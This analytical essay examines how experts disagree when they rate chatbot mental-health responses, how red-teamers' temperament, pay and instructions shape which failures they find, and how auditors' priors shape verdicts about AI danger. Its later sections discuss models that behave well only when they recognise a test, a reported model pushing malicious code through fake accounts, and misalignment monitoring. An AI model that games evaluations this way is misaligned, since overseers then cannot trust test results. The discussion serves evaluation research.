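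The negative alpha for boundaries is less strange than it looks, because a steady gap between raters can produce one by itself. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. They never agree, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time, so alpha is close to −1. Yet neither rater has ranked any response above another, so they can't have ranked them in opposite ways.

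The ICC for boundaries is tiny but positive, so the psychiatrists had a slight tendency to rank the responses alike. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 92% of all responses and to 96% of those that A gave a 4. A's score therefore made little difference to C's, and the paper's 96% figure is weak evidence that the two directly opposed each other.

Most of the disagreement on this scale came from raters having consistently different standards. If B's scores varied about as much as A's, the gaps between the three raters' averages account for roughly two-thirds of the variance. Differences between the responses account for about 9%.

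Some of the difference in standards may come from the wording of the scale. A score of 2 was for responses that both gave no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where appropriate, a recommendation to see a professional. Many responses may have fit neither description because they had no disclaimer but stayed within bounds and recommended a professional. C seems to have based its scores for these responses on the missing disclaimer, while A focused on the recommendation.

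Asking separate questions about the disclaimer, the overstepping and the recommendation could have removed much of the gap without changing anyone's clinical philosophy. The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters. C believed a chatbot needs to state its limits because it can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. More discussion of the scale wouldn't necessarily change this reasoned position about what users are owed.

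### More disagreement about suicide than ADHD

Jafari and colleagues measured, for each topic, how far the three scores for a response typically fell from their average. The distance was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

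The researchers describe disagreement as highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. They also had ten topics to choose from, so comparing one near the top with the one at the bottom tends to exaggerate the difference. Still, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide, self-harm and psychosis, where a mistake could be especially serious.

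Different attitudes to risk could produce this pattern, but so could the scale. If nearly all the ADHD responses were good, their scores would cluster near 5, leaving little room to disagree. Average scores for each topic would help show whether this happened.

### How a narrow range lowers an ICC

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, warn that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variety in the items as well as disagreement between raters. Suppose disagreement between raters adds a variance of 0.5 to their scores. If the responses range from dangerous to excellent, with a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. If the same raters judge only fairly good responses, with a variance of 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, even though they disagree just as much.

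In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine health experts rated 60 answers to questions from office workers. The answers came from two chatbots and a set of standard health materials. The ICC for overall quality was 0.93 across all the answers, but lower within each source, where the answers were more alike.

The psychiatrists rated responses from four capable models and scored few of them as harmful, so the low agreement about harm may partly reflect the narrow range of scores. But a narrow range can't explain the 1.69-point gap between A and C on boundaries, which doesn't depend on how much the responses varied.

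### Can researchers reduce expert disagreement?

Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The psychiatrists had already discussed the scales, they described coherent but different philosophies in their interviews, and there may be no correct answer to find. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers also worry that long discussions would measure how well a group conforms instead of what each expert thinks.

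The researchers have good evidence that experts can disagree systematically after some training, but weaker evidence that the disagreement can't be reduced. Ninety minutes of training isn't long for eight scales, and the researchers concede that better calibration might help. They interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings, so some explanations may be rationalisations. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

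The psychiatrists also had little context. They judged a single reply to an invented message, without seeing the person or knowing their history. B pointed out that two raters might picture different patients, and so could disagree about a response even if they shared every clinical principle. More context might remove some of this disagreement, though probably not all. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which clinicians assessed real patients, and agreement (kappa) still ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition.

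A more detailed rubric seems to increase agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined a rating for each of five aspects of safety. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

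The VERA-MH rubric settles the question that divided A and C. It classifies a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician who considers the omission serious cannot express that in the rating.

Even so, the three clinicians were not unanimous on 25% of the ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the most extreme, with one choosing best practice and the other high potential for harm. The worst behaviour that a clinician identifies decides the rating, so disagreement over a single item, such as whether a chatbot gave an adequate crisis resource, can move it from best to worst. A large gap on this scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two clinicians saw very different amounts of danger.

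The rubric may not be the only reason agreement was higher. The clinicians had intensive training, and the researchers checked agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. The ratings were spread fairly evenly between good, middling and harmful, so a narrow range was less of a problem than it may have been for the psychiatrists. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, which also employed the researchers. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture or shared rules about risk may have raised agreement. If so, the clinicians may have started with a common threshold that clinicians from elsewhere might not share.

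Physicians also agree well about specific medical actions. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 29 physicians judged 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a named antibiotic at a stated dose. Each action received three ratings on a nine-point scale with written definitions of harm. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, 95.5% of the ratings were concordant. However, the researchers counted ratings as concordant if they were no more than two points apart, and the figure excludes actions of uncertain value.

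Specific questions don't guarantee agreement, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians about whether a chatbot's response met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Each case had only about two judgments on average, so a larger panel would probably have split on more of them.

### Experts who change their minds

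Cybersecurity provides the repeat ratings that the psychiatrist study lacks. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software flaws to fix first. An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use the system professionally. The respondents disagreed about three of the questions even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated about four flaws, so this could happen if only around a quarter of individual ratings changed. Still, the changes mean that some of the disagreement between these professionals did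 not come from lasting differences in outlook.

Problems with the questions affected accuracy more than work experience or knowledge of the official documents did. Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which security experts and security students scored flaws more accurately than computer science students, but still gave a wide range of scores.

The psychiatrists' disagreement could be more durable than this, because C applied the same rule to hundreds of responses and could explain why. That would fit the idea that expertise makes some disagreements last longer by giving people standards they can defend. But no lay raters judged the same responses, so we can't tell whether the psychiatrists disagreed more or less than untrained people would have. We also don't know whether C would apply the rule as firmly nine months later.

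A small follow-up could answer part of this by having the same psychiatrists rate a sample of the responses again after several months, with separate items for the disclaimer and the recommendation to see a professional. If C then gave low scores only on the disclaimer item, the original scale would have caused much of the gap. If C still marked the responses down overall for lacking a disclaimer, the gap would more likely reflect C's conviction about what a chatbot owes its users.

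## How do red-teamers' dispositions affect what testing finds?

The three psychiatrists all judged the same 360 responses, whereas red-teamers choose the prompts that produce the responses. If no tester asks a chatbot about medication, even the strictest rater can't flag a dangerous dose. A disposition that affects what testers ask about therefore also affects which failures raters get to label.

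For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts, and one called it "a very hard exploration problem" because nobody could ever cover the whole space. Ten reused existing datasets, so one person's choices about where to look can carry over into other people's tests.

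### Two testers, one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of medical questions and 20% of requests for jokes about ethnic groups. Two testers make 1,000 attempts each. They are equally skilled and recognise every failure, but one worries more about medical harm and the other about prejudice.

| | Failure rate | First tester's attempts | Failures found | Second tester's attempts | Failures found |
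|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 800 | 16 | 200 | 4 |
| Jokes about ethnic groups | 20% | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 56 | 1,000 | 164 |

The first tester reports a failure rate of 5.6% and the second reports 16.4%. If 95% of users' requests are medical and the rest are for jokes, users experience a failure rate of 2.9%. The first tester also found four times as many medical failures as the second, which their lower overall rate doesn't show.

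Reporting each topic separately solves this problem, since both testers would then report 2% and 20%. It doesn't help with topics that neither tester tried. If the chatbot also gives harmful answers to half of all questions about immigration law, neither tester will find out.

Persistence also affects what testers find. If each attempt on a topic has an independent 5% chance of producing a failure, a tester who gives up after three attempts has a 14% chance of finding at least one, compared with 64% for a tester who makes 20 attempts.

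It is hard to predict how a given temperament would affect the results. An anxious tester might go straight to the topics that frighten them, or might avoid those topics.

### Why people red-team

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave, for their paper *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). ChatGPT had just been released, and few companies had formal red teams. Most participants attacked the models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about what these systems might do if nobody tested them openly. Others wanted a job in the field or attention on social media.

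These motives could lead people to find different failures. Some participants described games where the aim was to make a chatbot do something absurd, such as recommend cannibalism. Someone playing for laughs may never check whether a chatbot gives subtly wrong advice about benefits. Most participants kept no organised record of their attempts, and the community shared much of its knowledge through screenshots. Funny failures make better screenshots than dull ones, so they were probably overrepresented in what the public saw.

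Participants disagreed about whether offensive text is a serious harm. One thought avoiding it was commercially important but doubted it had much theoretical importance. Another said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." A third thought it depended on who was affected, so a rude reply in a private chat didn't matter but a social media bot that people could trick into insulting others did. A tester who considers offensive text trivial has little reason to look for it, but that view could reflect their values as easily as their temperament.

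The interviews can't show how common each view was. The researchers didn't ask directly about harms, and they recruited people who were already prominent in online discussions. They also approached 12 people who weren't men, but only four agreed to take part.

### Identity and exposure to disturbing material

Much red-teaming is now paid work. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe a workforce of employees, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers. They point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or raise concerns publicly. A company's own engineers may also overlook harms that mainly affect people unlike themselves, as happened in the early years of social media moderation.

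In their workshop proposal *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) raise similar questions about how organisations select red-teamers and what blind spots those red-teamers have. They note that non-disclosure agreements hide much of the work and that few researchers, if any, had studied it.

*STAR* (2024) compared red-teamers by identity as they tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes. Those who belonged to the targeted group succeeded in 41% of attempts and others in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Identity had a clearer effect on labelling. Raters from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 38% for other raters. The two groups of red-teamers could still have found different failures, because success rates measure only how often attempts worked.

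Looking for prejudice against one's own group can be distressing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who often face prejudice for not having attended a prestigious university in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice. Their distress rose (Cohen's *d* of about 1.1, a large effect) and they felt worse about how others saw their group, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the offensive material from that of doing a demanding task.

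By contrast, the crowdworkers in an earlier Anthropic project mostly enjoyed red-teaming (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The instructions encouraged them to choose topics within their own "risk tolerance", meaning how much disturbing material they were willing to face. This protects workers, but it also makes the topics they test depend on what they find upsetting. If most of them find a topic too upsetting, the dataset will contain few failures on that topic, even if the model often fails on it.

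Screening can have a similar effect. Kim, Lim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was a reasonable precaution, but it may have excluded the people most sensitive to this prejudice.

### Some testers find much more than others

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how good each person was at getting harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective. Controlling for these differences, and for how many attacks each person made, didn't significantly change the paper's main comparisons between AI models.

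An effective tester may be more skilled or have chosen topics where the models failed more often. For example, attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. The researchers had topic labels for only about 3% of the attacks, so they couldn't fully separate skill from choice of topic. They also collected the data anonymously, so they couldn't check whether testers' backgrounds predicted their success.

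The most active testers may have influenced both the list of failures and the chatbots' safety training. After each turn, testers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to make its chatbots safer. The company didn't define "harmful", so the scoring model probably learned largely from a few dozen people's own judgments about topics they had picked.

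The dataset also included no attacks that involved writing code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic staff found kinds of failure that the crowdworkers had missed.

Testers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the tester's rating. A tester's success rate therefore depends partly on who rates the attacks.

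Automated scoring doesn't remove disagreement about what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They also applied eight automated evaluators to the same 520 responses from an older Llama model. One evaluator counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%.

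Knowledge is the most obvious explanation for differences between testers. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues, in which people who rated their knowledge of such attacks higher tended to succeed more often. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) similarly found that participants who reported high expertise in both AI and security competitions generally scored highest, while 85% of those who reported neither completed at most one challenge. Both studies relied on self-ratings, which may also reflect confidence.

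Kim, Lim and colleagues found that participants' sensitivity to bias correlated with how many successful attacks they made (*r* = 0.49). With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. The participants also judged their own success, so those more sensitive to bias could have counted more replies as biased without provoking more biased replies.

### Instructions and organisations

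Testers may also search differently because their instructions differ. In 2022, Anthropic asked people to "make the AI behave badly", whereas the instructions for other exercises define one risk in detail. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length, their use of examples and the expertise they required.

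The researchers then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and the South Korean study. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same model generated 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five target models. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

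| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples: included / not included | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: included / not included | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Description of the harm: broad / medium / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Changing the type of harm testers looked for typically changed their odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). An organisation could therefore make a system seem safer or more dangerous by asking testers to look for a different type of harm.

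The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker. Each came with particular source instructions, so the comparison is between five documents that also differ in other ways. The study also had no human participants, who may ignore the instructions, get bored or avoid an upsetting topic. The main experiment can't show whether instructions matter more than who does the testing, because one model generated all the attacks.

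The effects of pay can also be mistaken for differences in personality. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused the same template with small changes. Their repetition may reflect the payment scheme rather than a lack of curiosity.

Organisations also decide which harms are worth finding. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red-teaming or related work. They found that organisations often missed subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release, and attribute such problems partly to organisational resistance and inertia. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field focuses too narrowly on flaws in individual models and neglects how people and institutions use them. A curious tester can't make up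 for this if the job excludes questions about how models are used.

### Has anyone measured red-teamers' temperament?

A search found no study that gave AI red-teamers a personality or risk-tolerance questionnaire and compared their answers with the failures they found. The South Korean study used psychological questionnaires, but mainly to measure how the work affected people's mood and self-image.

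The closest evidence comes from conventional hacking. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 33 security professionals who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Before starting, they completed the General Risk Propensity Scale, a test of reflective thinking, and two measures of how easily the wording of a problem sways people. People more willing to take risks made relatively more attempts to break into systems and collect data. More reflective people spent relatively less effort scouting the network and more moving through it.

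The result for risk-taking is fragile. The counts of each type of action varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed. The researchers say this made their tests more conservative, but such extra variation normally makes effects look more certain than they are. A rough correction, dividing the test statistics by 3.64, raises the *p*-value for the overall link between risk-taking and choice of tactics from 0.001 to about 0.7. The link with reflective thinking remains significant.

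The researchers also suggest that psychological differences may drive the choice of tactics more than expertise does. However, they tested whether experts took more actions overall, not whether experts preferred different tactics. They did test whether tactic preferences varied with the psychological measures, so the comparison is unfair to expertise.

A larger version of this study could be done with AI red-teamers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes the full hacking dataset, which includes a short Big Five questionnaire as well as the risk scale. But 33 people are too few to detect anything except a strong relationship. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level only if the true correlation is at least about 0.47, far larger than the 0.09 link between risk tolerance and hospital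 admissions.

Researchers don't yet know how much, if any, of the difference between AI red-teamers comes from temperament. Curiosity and enjoyment attract some people to the work, but nobody has shown that more curious testers find different failures than less curious testers with the same knowledge, instructions and pay.

The logging experiment suggested earlier could settle this if it included a few hundred testers, measured their expertise as well as their temperament, and ran over several sessions with different instructions. It would show whether testers returned to the same topics each time, and whether temperament predicted those topics better than expertise or instructions did.

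## How do prior beliefs about AI danger enter an auditor's verdict?

An auditor often has to judge a whole system from what raters and red-teamers have found. A dozen successful attacks may mean that the model is dangerous or that the tester was very persistent, and a clean record may reflect a safe model or a weak test. When the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, the auditor's prior can decide the verdict. Simple mathematics describes how a prior does this. Where auditors' priors come from is much less clear, because most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who aren't auditors.

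### Two priors, one piece of evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a prior and a piece of evidence should combine. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 30% is odds of 30 to 70.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is safe. Suppose a test result has a likelihood ratio of 5. An auditor with a 1% prior that the system is dangerous moves from odds of 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%. An auditor with a 30% prior moves from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68%. Both have read the result correctly, and they agree about how strong it is.

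More results of the same strength eventually bring them together, provided that each one is independent of the others:

| Results seen | Auditor who started at 1% | Auditor who started at 30% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 5% | 68% | 63 |
| 2 | 20% | 91% | 71 |
| 3 | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 |

The gap between the two auditors' probabilities more than doubles before it closes, even though the 30% auditor's odds stay about 42 times the other's throughout. The probabilities converge only because both approach 100%. Someone who saw only how the auditors responded to the first two results might wrongly conclude that the evidence was polarising them, or that one of them was reading it in bad faith.

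Whether the gap matters depends on the threshold for opposing a release. If both auditors would oppose it at any probability of danger above 10%, they disagree until the second result, then agree. A reassuring result would bring them to agreement sooner. If it were five times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one, the auditor who started at 30% would drop to about 8%, and both would approve the release.

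### When more evidence doesn't help

Weak evidence changes an auditor's prior belief very slowly. Three results with a likelihood ratio of 5 are enough to raise a probability from 1% to above 50%, but with a ratio of 1.1 it takes 49. Both figures assume the results are independent. If every test has the same blind spot, passes after the first add almost no evidence.

AI evaluation has this kind of blind spot, because a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 19% of the time, so a safe model is five times as likely to pass. If the dangerous model recognises the test nine times out of ten, and behaves as well as a safe one whenever it does, it will pass about 87% of the time. A safe model is then only 1.09 times as likely to pass. An auditor who initially thought there was a 30% chance that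 the model was dangerous should therefore lower that estimate only to 28% after a pass, instead of to 8%.

Two auditors with the same prior can disagree because they interpret the same passing result differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed in this way after the institute's hacking tests. They agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but not on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Repeating the test can't resolve that, so it would take a different experiment, such as one that changes how easily a model can recognise the test.

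Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. An auditor's verdict concerns behaviour outside the test, and auditors can differ in how they infer that behaviour from a pass. To find out whether they do, a researcher could ask each auditor for a prior, a verdict, and two estimates for each result: how likely it was if the system were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. If the ratio of these estimates is similar across auditors, their disagreement comes from their priors or thresholds, but if it varies, they disagree about what the tests show.

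### Does temperament predict beliefs about AI danger?

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the most relevant survey. About 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, moral values and risk-taking. They then rated their agreement with statements about AI, such as one supporting a pause or dramatic slowdown in its development.

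Fewer than 15% of the alignment researchers averaged at least 4 out of 5 on the General Risk Propensity Scale, the threshold for a strong risk-taking temperament. A score of 4 means agreeing, on average, that one is a risk-taker, and most people in any profession might not score that high. Without a comparison group for this scale, the figure can't show that alignment researchers are unusually cautious.

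The survey did compare Big Five scores with those of a general population sample. Alignment researchers scored higher on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. If so, the field may select for temperament before any of its members become auditors. But reading about catastrophe at work could also make people more anxious, and most of the respondents were men under 30, so the two samples may also have differed in age and gender.

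The researchers also trained a classifier that predicted people's positions from their trait scores significantly better than chance. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that temperament predicts beliefs about AI. However, the trait scores included moral values, and the best single predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty. The difference therefore seems to be more in values than in temperament. Support for a pause also depends on the downsides people expect it to have, so it is a poor measure of their prior beliefs about AI danger.

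The reported correlation between impatience for rewards and support for theoretical research was 0.19 (*p* = 0.03). With this many traits and positions to compare, chance alone would produce several correlations that strong.

The people who led alignment organisations had chosen to work on a danger, yet they were strikingly optimistic by temperament, on questions unrelated to AI. An optimist may worry about AI and still think the problem is solvable, which a single scale from "calm" to "worried" would miss.

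Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. One commenter suspected that established researchers had been too busy to take part, so the sample was more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" implies. The organisers replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The respondents were therefore not mere hobbyists, but they may still differ from colleagues who ignore forum posts or dislike personality questionnaires. At least one respondent worked at METR, but nobody audited a system as part of the survey.

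Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but wrongly thought that their colleagues did. Those timelines are from 2024 and matter less now than the mistake about colleagues' views. An auditor who adjusts an estimate towards what they think the field believes may be adjusting towards a belief that the field doesn't hold.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

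Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement instead of the personalities. The survey went to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for three of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
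|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The difference over the off switch is especially relevant to audits. An auditor who believes that people can always turn off a misbehaving system will read an alarming transcript as a fault to fix, while one who doubts it may read the same transcript as a warning of something irreversible. But the safety researchers' averages come from only about ten people, most of them from one fellowship programme.

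Field concludes from a survey that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain beliefs correlate with each other. But those beliefs would also correlate if experts ranged continuously from relaxed to alarmed, with most of them in the middle, so the survey doesn't establish that there are two camps.

Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible because a person can think that others exaggerate the probability of a disaster while their own, lower estimate still exceeds their threshold for concern.

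People who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation, though Field's conclusion describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong. The cause is also uncertain, because reading the arguments may convince people, or people who already find them silly may not bother to read them.

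Field tested the first possibility by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between passages were not significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. With groups that small, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if their effects differed by nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their worldviews. They may also have been updating in line with Bayes' rule, since a familiar argument in a new essay provides very little new evidence.

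Longer exposure to opposing views doesn't necessarily bring people's estimates of AI danger closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 AI experts and experienced forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, and neither group moved much towards the other. Evidence that took a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would have to be about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

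None of these experts were auditing a particular model, and auditors usually consider narrower questions. People who disagree about the year 2100 may still agree that this year's model can't run a laboratory unaided. But their disagreements will matter more as auditors consider broader questions and look further ahead.

### From an attitude to a measured judgment

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's attitudes to AI change what they do with its output, which opinion surveys can't show. The study involved 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. For each table, the worker had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

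A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes corrected the suggestions more often. They missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Overall, they were more accurate, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

This is good evidence that an attitude can predict strictness even where every item has a right answer, but weaker evidence that distrustful people are better judges. Beck and colleagues scored workers on the last seven tables, four of which contained errors. Rejecting more suggestions tends to improve accuracy when most of them are wrong.

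Two hypothetical workers have nearly the same ability to tell correct figures from wrong ones. The distrustful one catches 70% of errors and rejects 24% of correct figures, while the trusting one catches 60% and rejects 16%. On the experiment's mix of items, the distrustful worker would be right 73% of the time and the trusting one 70%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the trusting worker would be right more often, by 82% to 75%. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI company should prefer sceptical reviewers for a system that seldom fails.

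The researchers randomly gave workers either three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start, and this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Workers' attitudes a week earlier predicted their decisions better than the AI's record during the task did. Workers may have kept their prior beliefs despite that record, or they may not have noticed that the first three suggestions were wrong and so had no reason to change their minds.

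The study measured workers' attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about sceptical workers could explain the results. The task also didn't involve harm. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. An auditor's work is closer to catching the second kind of error, where suspicion is of limited use without knowing what to look for.

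### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR published its review of this part of the report in October.

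Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as their best guess, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

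Two auditors can reach the same verdict despite having different priors about misalignment, and their agreement may not last when a more capable model arrives. One auditor might think there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. Another might think misalignment is 50% likely, but that so limited a model would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned. Both put the overall risk at 0.5% and write "low". If they then audit a much more capable model, and both think a misaligned version would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first auditor's estimate stays at 0.5% and the second's rises to 25%.

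Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much judgment such a verdict requires. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this. The alignment tests and experience with earlier models both suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of how Anthropic trained these models.

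Arguing from earlier models relies on a prior belief about how closely a new model will resemble its predecessors. It is reasonable to expect some resemblance, but how much is a matter of opinion, and the report itself acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

No single argument establishes "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how the arguments combine. Suppose an auditor starts at 10% and thinks each of the other three arguments halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to 1.4%. If all three rely on the same assumption, together they may halve the odds only once, which leaves the probability at 5.3%. Anthropic lists one assumption that could matter here, which is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Two auditors could accept every sentence in the four arguments and still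 reach probabilities that differ almost fourfold.

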